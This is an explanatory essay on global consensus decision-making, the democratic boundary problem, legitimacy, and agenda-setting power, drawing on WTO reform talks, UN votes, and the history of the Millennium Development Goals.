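# Global decisions by consensus, and who sets the collective goal

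## What consensus means and what it takes for granted

A group decides by consensus when it passes a proposal because no member maintains an objection, whether or not all members favour it. Governments decide this way on world trade and on most resolutions of the United Nations General Assembly, and people often propose it as the fair way to take decisions that concern everyone on Earth. It appeals to them because no majority can override a member, and a poor country's objection counts for as much as a rich one's. Kanth (2026), in *Trade*, quotes a minister who led part of the 2026 reform talks at the World Trade Organization (WTO), the body of 166 members that sets rules for global trade. The minister noted that many governments there valued consensus because it "ensures equality in decision-making regardless of Members' size or economic power".

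A rule that requires everyone's agreement can still leave power in a few hands, or shut a minority out before discussion begins. Working out when that happens takes both political philosophy and two mathematical fields, social choice theory and game theory. Social choice theory studies how to combine individual preferences or judgements into a collective one. Game theory studies how people act when each person's outcome depends on what the others do.

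### Consensus, unanimity and majorities

Most international bodies use different decision rules for different kinds of business. Under a simple majority, a proposal passes with more than half of the votes. The Council of the European Union, where ministers of the 27 member states meet, takes procedural decisions this way, so 14 votes are enough, according to the Council's *How does the Council vote?*.

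A supermajority is a required share of votes above one half. For about 80% of its legislative work, the same Council needs the votes of 55% of the states (15 of 27), representing 65% of the EU's population. Under the WTO's *Agreement Establishing the World Trade Organization*, two thirds of the members must approve a new member's terms of entry, and three quarters must approve an official interpretation of the rules. The International Monetary Fund, which lends to countries in economic distress, gives larger economies more votes and requires 85% of the votes to change members' quotas, so the United States alone can block a change. These figures come from *Lit review of some international organisations* (rosehadshar, 2026), an informal review for the research organisation Forethought that took about 20 hours and drew partly on conversations with language models.

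The unanimity rule demands more than consensus because a proposal passes only if every member votes for it. Amendments to the WTO's article on decision-making come close to this, since they take effect only when all members have accepted them. A government that never replies blocks such an amendment just as one that refuses does.

In ordinary WTO decisions, by contrast, silence does not block a proposal. A WTO body has decided by consensus if no member present at the meeting formally objects. Absent governments therefore have no effect on the result, and a government that dislikes the proposal but stays quiet lets it pass. The Law of the Sea Convention defines consensus more briefly as "the absence of any formal objection" (United Nations, *Part XI. Section 4. The Authority*).

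In practice people mix up consensus and unanimity. The EU Council's unanimity rule covers foreign policy, the admission of new states and some taxation, yet an abstention does not prevent a decision. A state that wants to stop a foreign-policy measure has to vote against it, so the rule is closer to consensus than its name suggests. The UN is more careful with the terms. The United Nations' *How Decisions are Made at the UN*, a guide for student simulations, defines consensus as adopting a text without a vote, and governments may join a consensus while stating reservations about parts of the text. There is no consensus if one state asks for a vote, even when the other 192 agree on the text. By the guide's undated estimate, roughly 80% of General Assembly resolutions pass by consensus.

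If a member breaks consensus, the others may still be able to pass a resolution by vote. Breaking consensus amounts to a veto, the power of one member or group to stop a proposal, only if the others cannot turn to a vote. In March 2013 Syria, Iran and North Korea objected to the Arms Trade Treaty at a conference whose rules required consensus, and the treaty failed there. A few days later the General Assembly, where the three governments had no veto, adopted it by 154 votes to 3, with 23 abstentions, according to the legal commentary *What is the Meaning of “Consensus” in International Decision Making?*

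In the UN Security Council, whose resolutions can bind states, the five permanent members can veto substantive resolutions, but the ten elected members cannot. A permanent member vetoes a resolution only by voting against it. Resolution 344 of December 1973 passed with ten votes although four permanent members abstained and the fifth, China, did not participate, according to *Five members belonging to the Non-Aligned Movement*, a note on the Council's procedure. Presidential statements require consensus, as Security Council Report explained in *In Hindsight* (2014), so any elected member can block one too.

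Groups can also hold a veto. The International Seabed Authority, which manages mining of the seabed beyond national waters, has a council divided into chambers of states with similar interests. A later agreement, reproduced by ChanRobles Virtual Law Library, lets a majority in any one chamber block the council's decisions on many questions, even when two-thirds of the votes are in favor.

Why do governments not simply pick one rule and keep it? The higher the required share, the more members a proposer has to win over and the slower the body becomes. The lower the share, the more easily a majority can exploit the members it outvotes. rosehadshar takes this account from the legal scholars Posner and Sykes, and it fits the broad pattern in rosehadshar's survey, where the strictest rules mostly govern money, security and changes to the founding treaty. Those are the decisions on which a government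 has most to lose. But the slowness has a cost there too. In September 2026 eleven EU governments asked for limits on national vetoes in foreign policy. They wanted to go on seeking consensus, but they warned in their letter that if it prevented common action "we will have legitimacy but no strength", a line that the Hürriyet Daily News' *11 EU states push to curb foreign policy vetoes* quotes. (Legitimacy is an institution's right to make decisions that those subject to them have reason to treat as binding.)

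### Four choices that come before consensus

Before a group can decide by consensus, somebody must have settled who its members are, what the goal and the options are, what counts as agreement, and what makes the result binding. The WTO's founding treaty is a useful example because its drafters had to settle all four.

The WTO's membership list began with the governments that belonged to the 1947 trade agreement it replaced, together with the European Communities. Later applicants need the approval of two thirds of the members. Consensus could not have produced the first list, because before a group has members there is nobody whose objection could count. This difficulty is known as the boundary problem. The WTO's founding treaty reserves membership for states and for customs territories that run their own trade policy. A farmer whose livelihood depends on a tariff therefore has standing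 at the WTO, meaning a right to have their views or interests counted in its decisions, only through a government.

The collective goal is the aim by which a group ranks its options. In the preamble, that goal is higher living standards, full employment, more trade, and use of the world's resources in line with sustainable development. The drafters did not say which of these takes priority when they conflict, so two governments can both appeal to the agreed goal and want opposite things. Much also depends on the agenda setter, who decides which question the group faces and which options it considers.

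The status quo is always an option, even if no one proposes it, because it remains in force if the members agree on nothing. When the WTO's members failed to agree on a reform package in Cameroon in March 2026, as The Straits Times reported in *WTO says global trade system at critical juncture, urges reform*, the existing rules stayed in place and talks resumed in Geneva.

Drafters choose what happens when members stay silent or deadlock. Under the original text of the Law of the Sea Convention, a council member could object to a seabed mining plan that an expert commission had recommended. If conciliation then failed, the plan counted as approved unless the council rejected it by consensus. The state that had applied and any sponsor were excluded from that consensus. A single supporter among the remaining council members could therefore save a plan that a single opponent could have blocked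 under the usual consensus rule.

*Reform Proposals on Decision-Making at the WTO* (Naidu, 2026) compares the reform papers that governments and regional groups have submitted. They all affirm consensus but disagree about what it means. Australia has suggested a lighter test for procedural decisions, which would pass unless an important part of the interests concerned continued to oppose them. It also argues that the treaty already provides for a vote whenever consensus fails, so the veto persists only out of habit. African, Caribbean and Pacific governments reply that three quarters of a century of constant practice has made consensus the operative rule.

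Some of the proposals rely on silence procedures, which treat a member as consenting if it does not object by a deadline. This is convenient for a large delegation, but as Naidu points out, an under-resourced delegation that fails to follow a proceeding would unknowingly agree to the outcome.

Someone also has to establish that nobody objects. Under the Law of the Sea Convention, the president of the seabed council has 14 days to determine whether any member would formally object to a proposal. If one would, the president convenes a conciliation committee of at most nine members. The committee has another 14 days to find a version that no member would formally object to, and if it fails, it must report the grounds of the opposition. The UN Human Rights Council moved much faster in June 2007, when its president declared that it had adopted a package of procedures by consensus. Canada insisted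 that it had never consented or even seen the text, and the other members overruled its challenge by 46 to 1. *Consensus Declared* gives this account. It was published by UN Watch, an advocacy group hostile to the decision, but it points to a real gap in any consensus rule, since an objection cannot block a decision if the chair does not recognise it. The UN climate talks have seen similar disputes.

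Members who want to change how a group defines agreement usually have to do so under the existing definition. Every WTO member must accept an amendment to the consensus rule, including those that would lose their power to block decisions. The EU's treaty has a clause for moving from unanimity to qualified majority voting, but only a unanimous decision can trigger it (Verfassungsblog, 2026). The definition a group's founders choose is therefore hard to change, and members who join later inherit it.

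The last choice is whether decisions are binding. The WTO's main agreements bind all members, while some separate agreements bind only the governments that accept them. General Assembly resolutions are recommendations. The United Nations guide gives this as a reason to seek consensus, since governments that did not vote for a text are less likely to carry it out. That seems plausible, but the guide cites no data, and part of the link between consensus and compliance could exist because governments object least to texts that require little of them, which are also easier to carry out.

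### An example with three factions

Suppose one hundred people form three factions of 55, 30 and 15. They can choose the first faction's favourite (X1), the second's (X2), the third's (X3) or a compromise (B). If they can't agree, the status quo (Q) stays. The table gives the value of each option to each member of each faction, from 0 to 100, and the average over all one hundred people.

| Option | First faction (55 people) | Second faction (30 people) | Third faction (15 people) | Average |
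|---|---|---|---|---|
| X1 | 100 | 10 | 0 | 58 |
| X2 | 20 | 100 | 10 | 42.5 |
| X3 | 0 | 0 | 100 | 15 |
| B | 80 | 70 | 60 | 74 |
| Q | 40 | 30 | 50 | 38.5 |

Under a simple majority, the first faction can impose X1 with its own 55 votes. This is worth 100 to each of its members and leaves the other 45 people worse off than if the group had done nothing. The average is (55 × 100 + 30 × 10 + 15 × 0) / 100 = 58, well above the status quo's 38.5, so even a majority that ignores everybody else raises the average here.

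Now suppose the group decides by consensus, and people object to any proposal that is worse for them than Q. X1 draws 45 objections, X2 draws 70 and X3 draws 85. B draws none, because it raises the first faction from 40 to 80, the second from 30 to 70 and the third from 50 to 60. If the members fail to agree on B, they are left with Q. The first faction would prefer X1, but objections block it, and B is worth twice as much to that faction as Q.

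Economists call B a Pareto improvement on Q because it makes at least one person better off and nobody worse off. B is not a Pareto improvement on X1, because each member of the first faction would lose 20 points in moving from X1 to B. The averages in the last column assume that a point of value for one person equals a point for another, which is contestable. The finding that B is better than Q for everyone does not depend on that assumption, because it compares only each person's own points under B and Q.

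A two-thirds rule would also lead to B in this case, because only 55 people prefer X1 to the status quo, short of the 67 votes required, while all hundred support B. But if the first and third factions shared a favourite, they could use their 70 votes to impose it on the second.

Real negotiators have no such table, and they may disagree about who gains and who loses. In a 2026 discussion paper, which Kanth quotes at length, Switzerland proposed that WTO members agree not to block a decision that leaves their economic interests unaffected and gives them nothing to implement. The paper explicitly bases the idea on Pareto improvement. Several trade envoys saw the proposal as an attempt to end consensus. India, which had blocked the addition of an investment pact to the WTO's rules, has argued that agreements among some members can affect the others, for instance by drawing on the organisation's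 limited budget and negotiating time, as The Indian Express reported in *India sets terms to advance talks on WTO plurilateral deal* (2026). If India is right, a pact that binds only its signatories can still leave outsiders worse off, and the Swiss test would depend on who judges whether a member's interests are affected.

The hundred people don't need to have that argument. They know who belongs to the group and what each option is worth to everyone. B is already one of the options, nobody holds out for a better deal, and everyone will keep to whatever they agree on. These are the most favorable conditions for consensus, and later sections change the example to show how consensus can fail.

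## Whose agreement counts, and why it would bind anyone

If the first faction in that example had been the whole group, its 55 members would have adopted X1 without objection, and the 45 people harmed by X1 could not have blocked it. Adding people also changes the result. If the group admits five neighbours who would lose from B, B no longer has consensus, and all hundred stay with Q unless someone finds a better option.

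Membership matters more under consensus than under majority rule, because a new member of a consensus body can stop it from acting, while a new voter in a large electorate only slightly dilutes everyone else's vote. Most philosophers who write about membership have voting in mind, and their more inclusive proposals become much less workable when every new member gets a veto.

### A vote that needs voters

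Robert Dahl, an American political scientist, complained in 1970 that the great philosophers of democracy had almost totally neglected the question of who makes up "the people". Frederick Whelan named this the boundary problem in 1983 and argued that voting cannot solve it, because a vote on who may vote would first require another vote to choose its voters, and so on without end.

Arrhenius's *The Democratic Boundary Problem Reconsidered* includes the Good Friday Agreement of 1998 as one of its practical cases. Voters in Northern Ireland and the Republic of Ireland approved the agreement in referendums, while the people of Great Britain took part only through their government. An old-style unionist would have wanted a vote across the United Kingdom, or in Northern Ireland alone. An Irish nationalist would have called both electorates arbitrary. Each could be a sincere democrat, and a referendum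 to choose the right electorate would have raised the same dispute about who should vote.

Arrhenius thinks the regress rests on a mistake, because nothing forces a group to settle its membership by voting. Utilitarians, who judge actions by their effect on people's wellbeing, argue about what wellbeing is rather than voting on it, and democrats can argue about membership in the same way. That seems logically right, but it is less helpful to the founders of an actual institution, who may disagree about the correct theory and still need a list of members before the first meeting.

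Even if everyone on Earth could take part in global decisions, someone would still have to decide which decisions are global. When a foreign reporter asked Brazil's president about deforestation in 2019, he replied that the Amazon "is Brazil's, not yours" (quoted in Afnan, *Globalisation, Legitimacy and Public Deliberation*). Miller (2020, reprinted in Bowman's *Studies on the boundary problem in democratic theory*, 2022) separates three things that a solution must settle together: who takes part, where and to whom the decisions apply, and which issues the body may decide. Including everyone settles only the first, so a world assembly of every Brazilian and every foreigner would still have to establish that it had authority over forests.

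### Affected, subject, or attached

The most popular criterion gives a say to everyone whose interests a decision affects. Warren (2017) explains in *The All Affected Interests Principle* that this appeals because people without a say in what significantly affects them are at the mercy of forces they can barely control. The idea dates back at least to 1295, when Edward I of England summoned bishops and abbots to Parliament using the Latin maxim that what touches all needs the approval of all.

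Arrhenius gives the modern example of Sweden's Barsebäck nuclear plant, built on the coast opposite Copenhagen, with all of the Danish capital within 40 kilometres. Swedish voters controlled the choice of site through their parliament, but the Danes, who would arguably have suffered most from a serious accident, had almost no democratic influence over it.

The philosopher Robert Goodin argued in 2007 that anyone who applies this criterion consistently must give nearly everyone a vote on nearly everything. *The boundary problem in democratic theory* (Song, 2012) explains the argument. For example, group X might have to choose between two policies. The first gives X a benefit of 10 and group Y a loss of 10, while the second gives X a benefit of 5 and doesn't affect Y. If only people actually affected by the decision may vote, Y qualifies only if the first policy wins, so nobody can determine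 who may vote until the result is known.

Goodin would include everyone the decision might affect. Who that is depends on which options are on the ballot, and somebody chose those options. To keep that choice from determining who is included, Goodin counts everyone with a possible stake in "any possible question that might possibly appear on any possible ballot", which is virtually the whole world.

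Arrhenius, who supplies the numbers in the example, replies that Y has 10 points at stake whichever policy wins. The options being considered determine who is affected, so who gets a say does not depend on the result. People who would be affected only by some other choice can be left out, or can have influence in proportion to the chance that their interests are at stake. This removes the circularity, but Goodin's worry still applies to the list of options, which the reply takes as given. If the status quo already leaves Y 10 points worse off and every listed option keeps that harm in place, Y has nothing at stake in the choice and gets no say, because nobody listed an option that would remove the harm.

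Other replies include a wide range of affected people but limit what they can claim. Some philosophers would give people influence in proportion to their stake in a decision. Song points out that this could be more radical than equal votes, since Latin Americans would deserve a greater voice than US citizens in some US trade decisions. Somebody would also have to measure the stakes, and everyone would have a reason to exaggerate their own. Angell and Huseby, in *The All Affected Principle*, discuss an alternative that gives each person the same total voting power to spread across decisions as they like.

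The libertarian philosopher Robert Nozick attacked the criterion by imagining four men who propose to the same woman. Her answer affects all of them deeply, yet nobody thinks the five should vote on it. Arrhenius answers that people can have a say without having a vote. The suitors may send her poems, for example, while she keeps a veto. *Democratically Binding* (Goodin, 2011) also argues that democracy should limit which matters people can vote on, even if it sets no limit on who votes.

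Miller goes further and denies that affected people are generally entitled to take part. Job applicants have a great deal at stake in an appointment, but they are owed only fair consideration, and they do not sit on the selection committee. By that standard, Sweden owed the Danes safety and perhaps consultation, but not votes. This answer is attractive for a consensus body, where a seat comes with a veto. However, people who depend on others to consider their interests have little recourse when the others fail to do so. Opponents of women's suffrage used to make much the same argument about wives, whose husbands would supposedly look after their interests.

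A narrower criterion gives a say only to those who have to obey the decision. Its defenders appeal to personal autonomy. They argue that a government that can force people to comply shapes their lives, and that a vote gives them some protection against it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Global Democracy* illustrates the difference between being bound and being affected with the example of people in countries outside the WTO. The WTO's rules do not bind them, but the tariff system it regulates affects them.

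Subjection to a state's laws also reaches further than it first appears. Anyone who rode in a car in Sweden without a seat belt would be liable to prosecution, so on one reading the Swedish seat-belt law binds everyone in the world. Goodin notes in a chapter of Fung and Gray (2024), *Subjection, Interaction, Power, and Domination*, that many states also claim a right to prosecute foreigners abroad for counterfeiting their currency or planning terrorism. Miller replies that a law someone will probably never encounter does not shape their life, and that states should mostly stop legislating for foreigners instead of giving them a vote.

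The subjection criterion faces a more basic difficulty when a global rule is new. No one is subject to the rule until an institution has the power to make it, so the criterion cannot determine whom the founders of that institution should invite. Goodin and Arrhenius (2024), in *Enfranchising all subjected*, suggest treating subjection as one way of being affected, which would leave the broader criterion of being affected to settle most questions of who is included.

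Will Kymlicka, a Canadian political philosopher, starts from attachment instead. On this view, people share a fate when they care about one another's fate and want to share it. Exposure to the same forces is not enough. Miller gives practical reasons to value such bonds. People who feel solidarity are more willing to obey a decision they voted against, and majorities are more reluctant to impose one that others would find intolerable. A stable membership also gives those who lose one vote a chance to win the next. Song reaches a similar conclusion without relying on nationality, arguing that existing states secure rights, sustain trust and make clear whom representatives answer to.

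The evidence about country size is mixed. Song cites studies that found the highest turnout in very small countries, but also a statistical study that found larger countries score slightly better on some measures of democracy. One of those measures rates Switzerland as fully democratic from the 1840s, more than a century before Swiss women could vote nationally, so it doesn't reliably show whether a huge electorate can treat its members as equals.

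Goodin objects that whom people feel attached to is morally arbitrary. On his account, shared history matters because people who share it usually affect one another. The attachment view helps to explain why some groups decide well together, but it explains much less about what they owe to outsiders. Islanders who are losing land to a rising sea still have a complaint even if the countries with the highest emissions feel no bond with them.

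### Whether humanity could act as one group

In *Can there be a global demos?*, List and Koenig-Archibugi (2009) argue that this debate has dwelt on who the members are and neglected what they can do together. They begin with a membership criterion, and they think that being affected by global issues makes all of humanity a plausible candidate for a demos, a people that governs itself. Then they ask whether the candidate group could be organised democratically so that it functions as an agent, as a well-run state does. An agent, in their thin sense, has beliefs and preferences and acts on them. The group need not have democratic institutions yet, as long as it is capable of working through them.

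Two conditions make this testable. One is that the group members' views add up to a coherent collective preference. In one example, the world is split evenly over whether all countries, only rich ones or none should cut emissions. Depending on how each third ranks the options, one majority can prefer the first option to the second, another the second to the third, and another the third to the first. In that case, there is no answer to what humanity wants.

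The other condition is enough internal cohesion to carry out a decision. Suppose one of the three camps grows into a majority of the world. That camp now wins every vote, so the circle disappears, but the world is as divided as before. List and Koenig-Archibugi therefore look for agreement on what an issue is about, even among people who disagree on what to do. One sign of such agreement is that people can place the options along a single line, such as from weaker to stronger action, and each person likes an option less the further it lies from their favourite point.

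List and Koenig-Archibugi apply the idea to the talks that created the International Criminal Court. In the mid-1990s some governments wanted a strong, independent court, some wanted a weak one or none, and others wanted one that answered to the UN Security Council. Early on, each option might have lost a vote to another. In July 1998 governments adopted the court's statute by 120 votes to 7, with 21 abstentions. The conference chair had offered a package with some concessions, but List and Koenig-Archibugi give most of the credit to years of discussion among officials, lawyers and campaigners, which persuaded undeclared states to support a strong court.

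The case shows that governments' positions can converge. It is weaker evidence about humanity as a whole because governments stand in for their populations, as List and Koenig-Archibugi acknowledge. More than half of the world's people live in countries that have not joined the court, including China, India and the United States.

Their approach allows separate membership for each issue. One person can belong to one people for decisions about London and to another for decisions about a university, so global membership on climate would not require global membership on schools. Song objects that a membership that changes with every decision would leave no time for solidarity to grow, and that people would spend their energy arguing over who may take part. A standing body with a limited list of global subjects would avoid most of these problems. Goodin proposes something similar, a higher tier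 of government in which everyone has one vote and local matters stay local. Nili (2017) doubts that this is the right starting point and calls the boundary problem a distraction in thinking about global reform.

### Counting states and counting people

Existing global bodies mostly avoid these questions by counting states. The 97 least populous of the United Nations' 193 members form a majority but contain fewer than one in twenty of the world's people. Counting people instead would let India and China outvote more than a hundred smaller countries combined.

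Lionel Penrose, a British geneticist, worked out a compromise in *The Elementary Statistics of Majority Voting* (1946). Suppose each country holds a national vote and its delegate follows the majority. A citizen then affects the world result only if their vote decides the national result and their country's vote decides the world one. If *n* citizens vote as if by tossing coins, the chance that a given citizen breaks a tie is roughly √(2/(π*n*)). That is about 1 in 125 in a country of 10,000 voters and about 1 in 48,000 in a country of 1.47 billion.

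The larger country has 147,000 times as many people, but each of them is only about 383 times less likely to tip the national vote. Giving that country 383 times the weight in the world body therefore roughly equalizes individuals' influence, provided no single country dominates. In general, the weights should be proportional to the square root of population. The table applies this rule to rounded current populations, treats everyone as a voter, and sets Tuvalu's weight at 1.

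| Country | Population | One vote per state | Weight by population | Square-root weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tuvalu | 10,000 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Norway | 5.6 million | 1 | 560 | 24 |
| Nigeria | 240 million | 1 | 24,000 | 155 |
| United States | 350 million | 1 | 35,000 | 187 |
| India | 1.47 billion | 1 | 147,000 | 383 |

Voters share news, parties and economic conditions, so national results swing far more than they would if people voted independently, as the square-root rule assumes. Using election data, the statistician Andrew Gelman and colleagues argued in 2004 that the rule therefore gives large populations too little weight. The rule also assumes that governments follow their citizens, but only around half of states are democracies, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia. Under consensus, the weights have no effect, because Tuvalu and India can each block a decision.

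Counting by states also leaves out people who are outvoted in their own country. Suppose there are three countries of equal size, and 51% of people favour a proposal in two of them, but nobody does in the third. Two of the three delegates vote yes, although only 34% of the people agree. The tens of millions of Kurds are a minority in Turkey, Iran, Iraq and Syria, and no government represents them as a people. Counting individuals would give them votes, but they would make up well under 1% of the total. They could easily become a persistent minority, a group outvoted on nearly every issue it cares about.

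Stateless people have no government to object on their behalf. The UN refugee agency counts about 4.4 million people who are stateless or of undetermined nationality and believes the real number is higher. A worldwide vote could include them if somebody registered them.

A count of living people leaves out those not yet born, who will live longest with decisions about climate or nuclear waste. In Bowman's collection, Arrhenius considers giving them "guardian angels" who vote in their interests, and finds that some versions of the affected-interests criterion then lead to total utilitarianism, the view that the best outcome has the greatest total wellbeing. On those versions, deciding who votes would also settle a large question about what to aim for. The collection also covers whether AI systems could qualify as members. People who design AI to follow humanity's combined values face a similar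 problem when they choose whose values to include.

### Why a decision would bind those who dislike it

Knowing who the members are does not explain why any of them should obey. Christiano (2012), in *Is democratic legitimacy possible for international institutions?*, describes a legitimate institution as one whose decisions create weighty duties that do not depend on what was decided. A government then has reason to comply with a decision because the institution made it, even if the government thinks the decision is bad. Legitimacy in this sense differs from people's belief that an institution is legitimate, which a survey could measure.

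Christiano argues that such a duty could come from good results, the consent of the members, or a democratic process. Good results alone cannot create the duty when members disagree about what counts as good, and that disagreement is usually why they need a common decision.

International law relies heavily on consent. A state that ratifies a treaty has accepted its terms, much as a person accepts a contract. Christiano has defended state consent in several works, provided that governments represent their people and the bargaining is fair. It is not fair if a poor country signs because refusal would ruin it. *Climate Change and State Consent* (2015) also limits the right to refuse. Where states must cooperate to prevent grave harm, a government that stays out owes the others an acceptable explanation. These conditions improve the argument from consent, but they also make it depend on judgements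 of fairness that the parties may dispute.

Consensus is a weaker basis for obligation than a signature, because a delegate who stays silent may agree, or may be tired or afraid of standing alone. Someone who agreed to the procedure beforehand, knowing that silence would count as acceptance, has some reason to abide by the result. A group that never joined, or whose government never consulted it, has much less reason to do so.

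Allen Buchanan, a philosopher, and Robert Keohane, a political scientist, concluded in *The Legitimacy of Global Governance Institutions* (2006) that the consent of states is not enough to make an institution legitimate and that global democracy is out of reach for now. They wanted a standard that existing institutions could meet. Under theirs, an institution must keep the consent of democratic states, respect basic human rights, deliver benefits that no feasible alternative would, and live up to its own stated goals and procedures. Outsiders often cannot tell whether an institution meets these requirements, so it must also release reliable information and let critics challenge its terms.

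This standard is easier to apply than requiring a world electorate, and it does not let undemocratic governments withhold legitimacy. But it gives a lot of discretion to whoever judges the benefits. An institution can be better than any available alternative and still divide its gains very unequally.

### Agreeing on rules without agreeing on reasons

In *Political Liberalism* (1993), the American philosopher John Rawls thought that people with very different values could owe allegiance to the same rules, at least within a democratic society. He called this an overlapping consensus. A Catholic, a Muslim and an atheist might each accept religious freedom on grounds drawn from their own beliefs. Rawls contrasted this with a truce, which each side keeps only while it lacks the strength to win. People in an overlapping consensus would keep the rules even if the balance of power moved in their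 favour. Consensus in this sense requires people to support the rules, while a decision can also be called consensus when nobody objects to it.

The Universal Declaration of Human Rights is the best-known attempt at something similar for the whole world. While it was being drafted, UNESCO, the UN's cultural organisation, asked thinkers from many traditions what human rights are based on. The French philosopher Jacques Maritain reported that people with opposed ideologies could agree on a list of rights as long as nobody asked them why. The drafters took the same approach. Brazil wanted the first article to say that human beings are made in the image of God, and an earlier draft had traced reason and conscience to nature, but the final text mentions neither source.

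The General Assembly adopted the Declaration on 10 December 1948 by 48 votes to 0, with eight abstentions. The Soviet Union and five other communist-governed members abstained, as did Saudi Arabia and South Africa. Honduras and Yemen did not vote. Several of the abstainers disagreed with the Declaration's content as well as its philosophy. Saudi Arabia objected to the freedom to change one's religion, and South Africa was building apartheid.

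The UN then had 58 members, only four of them in Africa: Egypt, Ethiopia, Liberia and South Africa. The UN estimates that some 750 million people, nearly a third of humanity, lived in dependent territories when it was founded in 1945. India, Pakistan and Burma had become independent by 1948 and voted for the Declaration, but most of Africa and much of South-East Asia and the Caribbean remained under colonial rule. People in these territories had no vote on the Declaration, although its second article gives them the same rights as everyone else.

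The political theorist Chantal Mouffe argued in *The Democratic Paradox* (2000) that every consensus is the temporary result of somebody's power and leaves someone out. Rawls's version of consensus covers only people with "reasonable" views, and Mouffe regarded the line between reasonable and unreasonable as a political choice presented as a moral one. Once a group describes its decision as what all reasonable people accept, anyone who objects looks unreasonable.

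The objection weakens any claim that the 1948 vote spoke for humanity. It does less damage to the idea of shared rules, because majority voting and bargaining also leave people out, and Mouffe too thought that opponents need some common commitment to liberty and equality. A group should therefore keep its membership and terms open to challenge after it has agreed.

Many of those excluded from the original vote on the Universal Declaration later endorsed it. On 14 December 1960, after many African states had joined, the General Assembly adopted a declaration on independence for colonial peoples that called on all states to observe the Universal Declaration. It passed by 89 votes to 0, with nine abstentions, including Britain, France, Portugal and the United States. The 1960 vote is better evidence of worldwide support than the original one, because governments with good reason to resent their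 exclusion still endorsed the document. But this support came from governments, and the Universal Declaration still has no article on the rights of minorities. The Assembly left one out in 1948 because its members could not find a uniform solution for every state.

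## Who sets the goal and the list of options

Members of a consensus body often decide only whether to object to a proposal that someone else wrote. Newly independent African states were in much the same position in 1960, when they endorsed the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, which other governments had finished writing twelve years earlier. They could support the text or decline to, but the vote gave them no chance to add the missing article on minorities.

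### The power to propose

*Political Resource Allocation, Controlled Agendas, and the Status Quo* (Romer and Rosenthal, 1978) introduced the standard model of the advantage this gives the writer. The agenda setter in the model is an official, such as a school superintendent, who alone can propose a budget to the voters. If a majority rejects it, spending goes to a level that the law sets in advance, which may be last year's budget or zero. The official wants the largest budget that will pass. Each voter has a favourite level of spending and likes a budget less the further it is from that level.

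A voter whose favourite school budget is 100, and who dislikes overspending and underspending equally, accepts anything up to 120 if rejection would leave the schools with 80. If rejection would leave them with nothing, the voter accepts anything up to 200. In general, a voter with favourite level *m* who faces a lower status quo *q* accepts up to 2*m* − *q*, so a worse status quo lets the official ask for more.

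Suppose three voters favour school budgets of 60, 100 and 140, and the budget will be zero if they reject the official's proposal. A majority will pass a budget of 200. If rival proposals could compete, the result would be 100, the middle voter's favourite. Under consensus, the official has to satisfy the most reluctant voter and can get only 120. That voter still consents to twice the spending they wanted, because the alternative is no schools.

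Romer and Rosenthal give the example of a highway department that wants to replace a bridge. The worse the old bridge is, the more the department can spend on the new one. If the old bridge is bad enough, voters approve a design so expensive that all of them would prefer a cheaper one, but nobody can put a cheaper one on the ballot.

Romer and Rosenthal saw a way to test the model in Oregon, where school boards could raise a certain sum without a vote. The sum depended on what the district had spent in 1916, and in many districts it was zero. If the model was right, districts with a sum of zero should spend more than similar districts with a generous guaranteed sum. In a follow-up study published in 1979, they found a pattern that broadly fitted the prediction.

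The same thing can happen to the hundred people in the three-faction example if they have a sixth option, C. C is worth 90 to each member of the first faction, 35 to each member of the second and 52 to each member of the third.

| Option | First faction (55 people) | Second faction (30 people) | Third faction (15 people) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q (status quo) | 40 | 30 | 50 | 38.5 |
| B | 80 | 70 | 60 | 74 |
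| C | 90 | 35 | 52 | 67.8 |

If only the first faction can make proposals, it will propose C and not mention B. Everyone prefers C to Q, so C would pass even under the unanimity rule. C's average is (55 × 90 + 30 × 35 + 15 × 52) / 100 = 67.8, which is 6.2 points below B's. The first faction gets about 94% of the group's total gain over the status quo under C, compared with 62% under B.

A crisis would help the proposer further. If the value of Q fell to 5 for the second faction and 0 for the third, neither would have reason to object even to X1, the first faction's favourite, which is worth 10 to the second faction and 0 to the third.

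Unanimous consent to C therefore shows that C is better for everyone than doing nothing. It is no evidence that the members would have picked C from a full list, or that they had a fair say in the goal. The goal matters as much as the list. Members who prefer B could appeal to the agreed goal if it were to seek the highest average, but not if it is only to leave nobody worse off, because B and C both meet that goal.

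The second faction might refuse C and wait for B. People behave this way in the ultimatum game, a laboratory experiment in which one player proposes how to split some money and the other can only accept or refuse. Players often refuse offers below about a fifth of the total, even though refusing leaves them with nothing. But a faction can hold out for B only if it knows B is possible and can put up with Q in the meantime.

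Having to come back with new offers does not necessarily weaken a proposer either. *Who Controls the Agenda Controls the Legislature* (Ali, Bernheim and colleagues, 2023) studies a legislature that votes on a series of proposals, each against whatever passed last. The voters look ahead, and the proposer cannot make binding promises about later proposals. The proposer still gets its favourite outcome from any starting point if the possible policies are varied enough, because it can assemble a different winning coalition at each step. This would not work under consensus, because each step would have to leave nobody worse off than the last, so the first faction could never get from the original Q to X1.

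These results also rest on strong assumptions about what people know. In *The Setter Model*, Rosenthal (2012) acknowledged that the original model puts "enormous, restrictive structure" on politics. A proposer who was unsure how little the second faction would accept might offer more than 35 to be safe. International officials also rarely have complete control over what is proposed, as the proposer does in the model, but they often have some.

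### Two sets of goals for the world

The United Nations has produced two lists of world development goals this century. The first, the eight Millennium Development Goals (MDGs), ran until 2015 and included halving extreme poverty. From 2001 they came to be accepted as "consensus objectives" (Fukuda-Parr and Hulme, 2009, *International Norm Dynamics and ‘the End of Poverty’*), although no assembly of governments had negotiated the final list.

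Much of the list of Millennium Development Goals came from aid donors. In 1996 the aid committee of the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, published its International Development Goals. *The Millennium Development Goals (MDGs)* (Hulme, 2009) describes how Clare Short, then Britain's development minister, promoted them around the world. She was surprised that some African and Asian leaders were unenthusiastic about goals that rich nations had produced.

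Kofi Annan, the UN Secretary-General, wanted a declaration for the September 2000 summit that no government would oppose. He had his adviser John Ruggie draft a report for governments to work from. Governments had agreed several times at UN conferences to aim for universal access to reproductive health care, but this goal was not in the report Annan launched in April.

Hulme traces the omission to the Group of 77, a bloc of about 130 developing countries. Its members disagreed about reproductive health, but by custom the bloc took only positions that its most conservative members could accept. A few governments, led by Sudan and including Libya and Iran, could therefore decide the whole bloc's position. The Vatican was their ally outside the bloc. Annan would not put forward a document that most UN members might reject. European governments argued strongly for the goal and lost. In effect,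 a few members of one bloc had kept the goal off the agenda for every country, months before the General Assembly voted.

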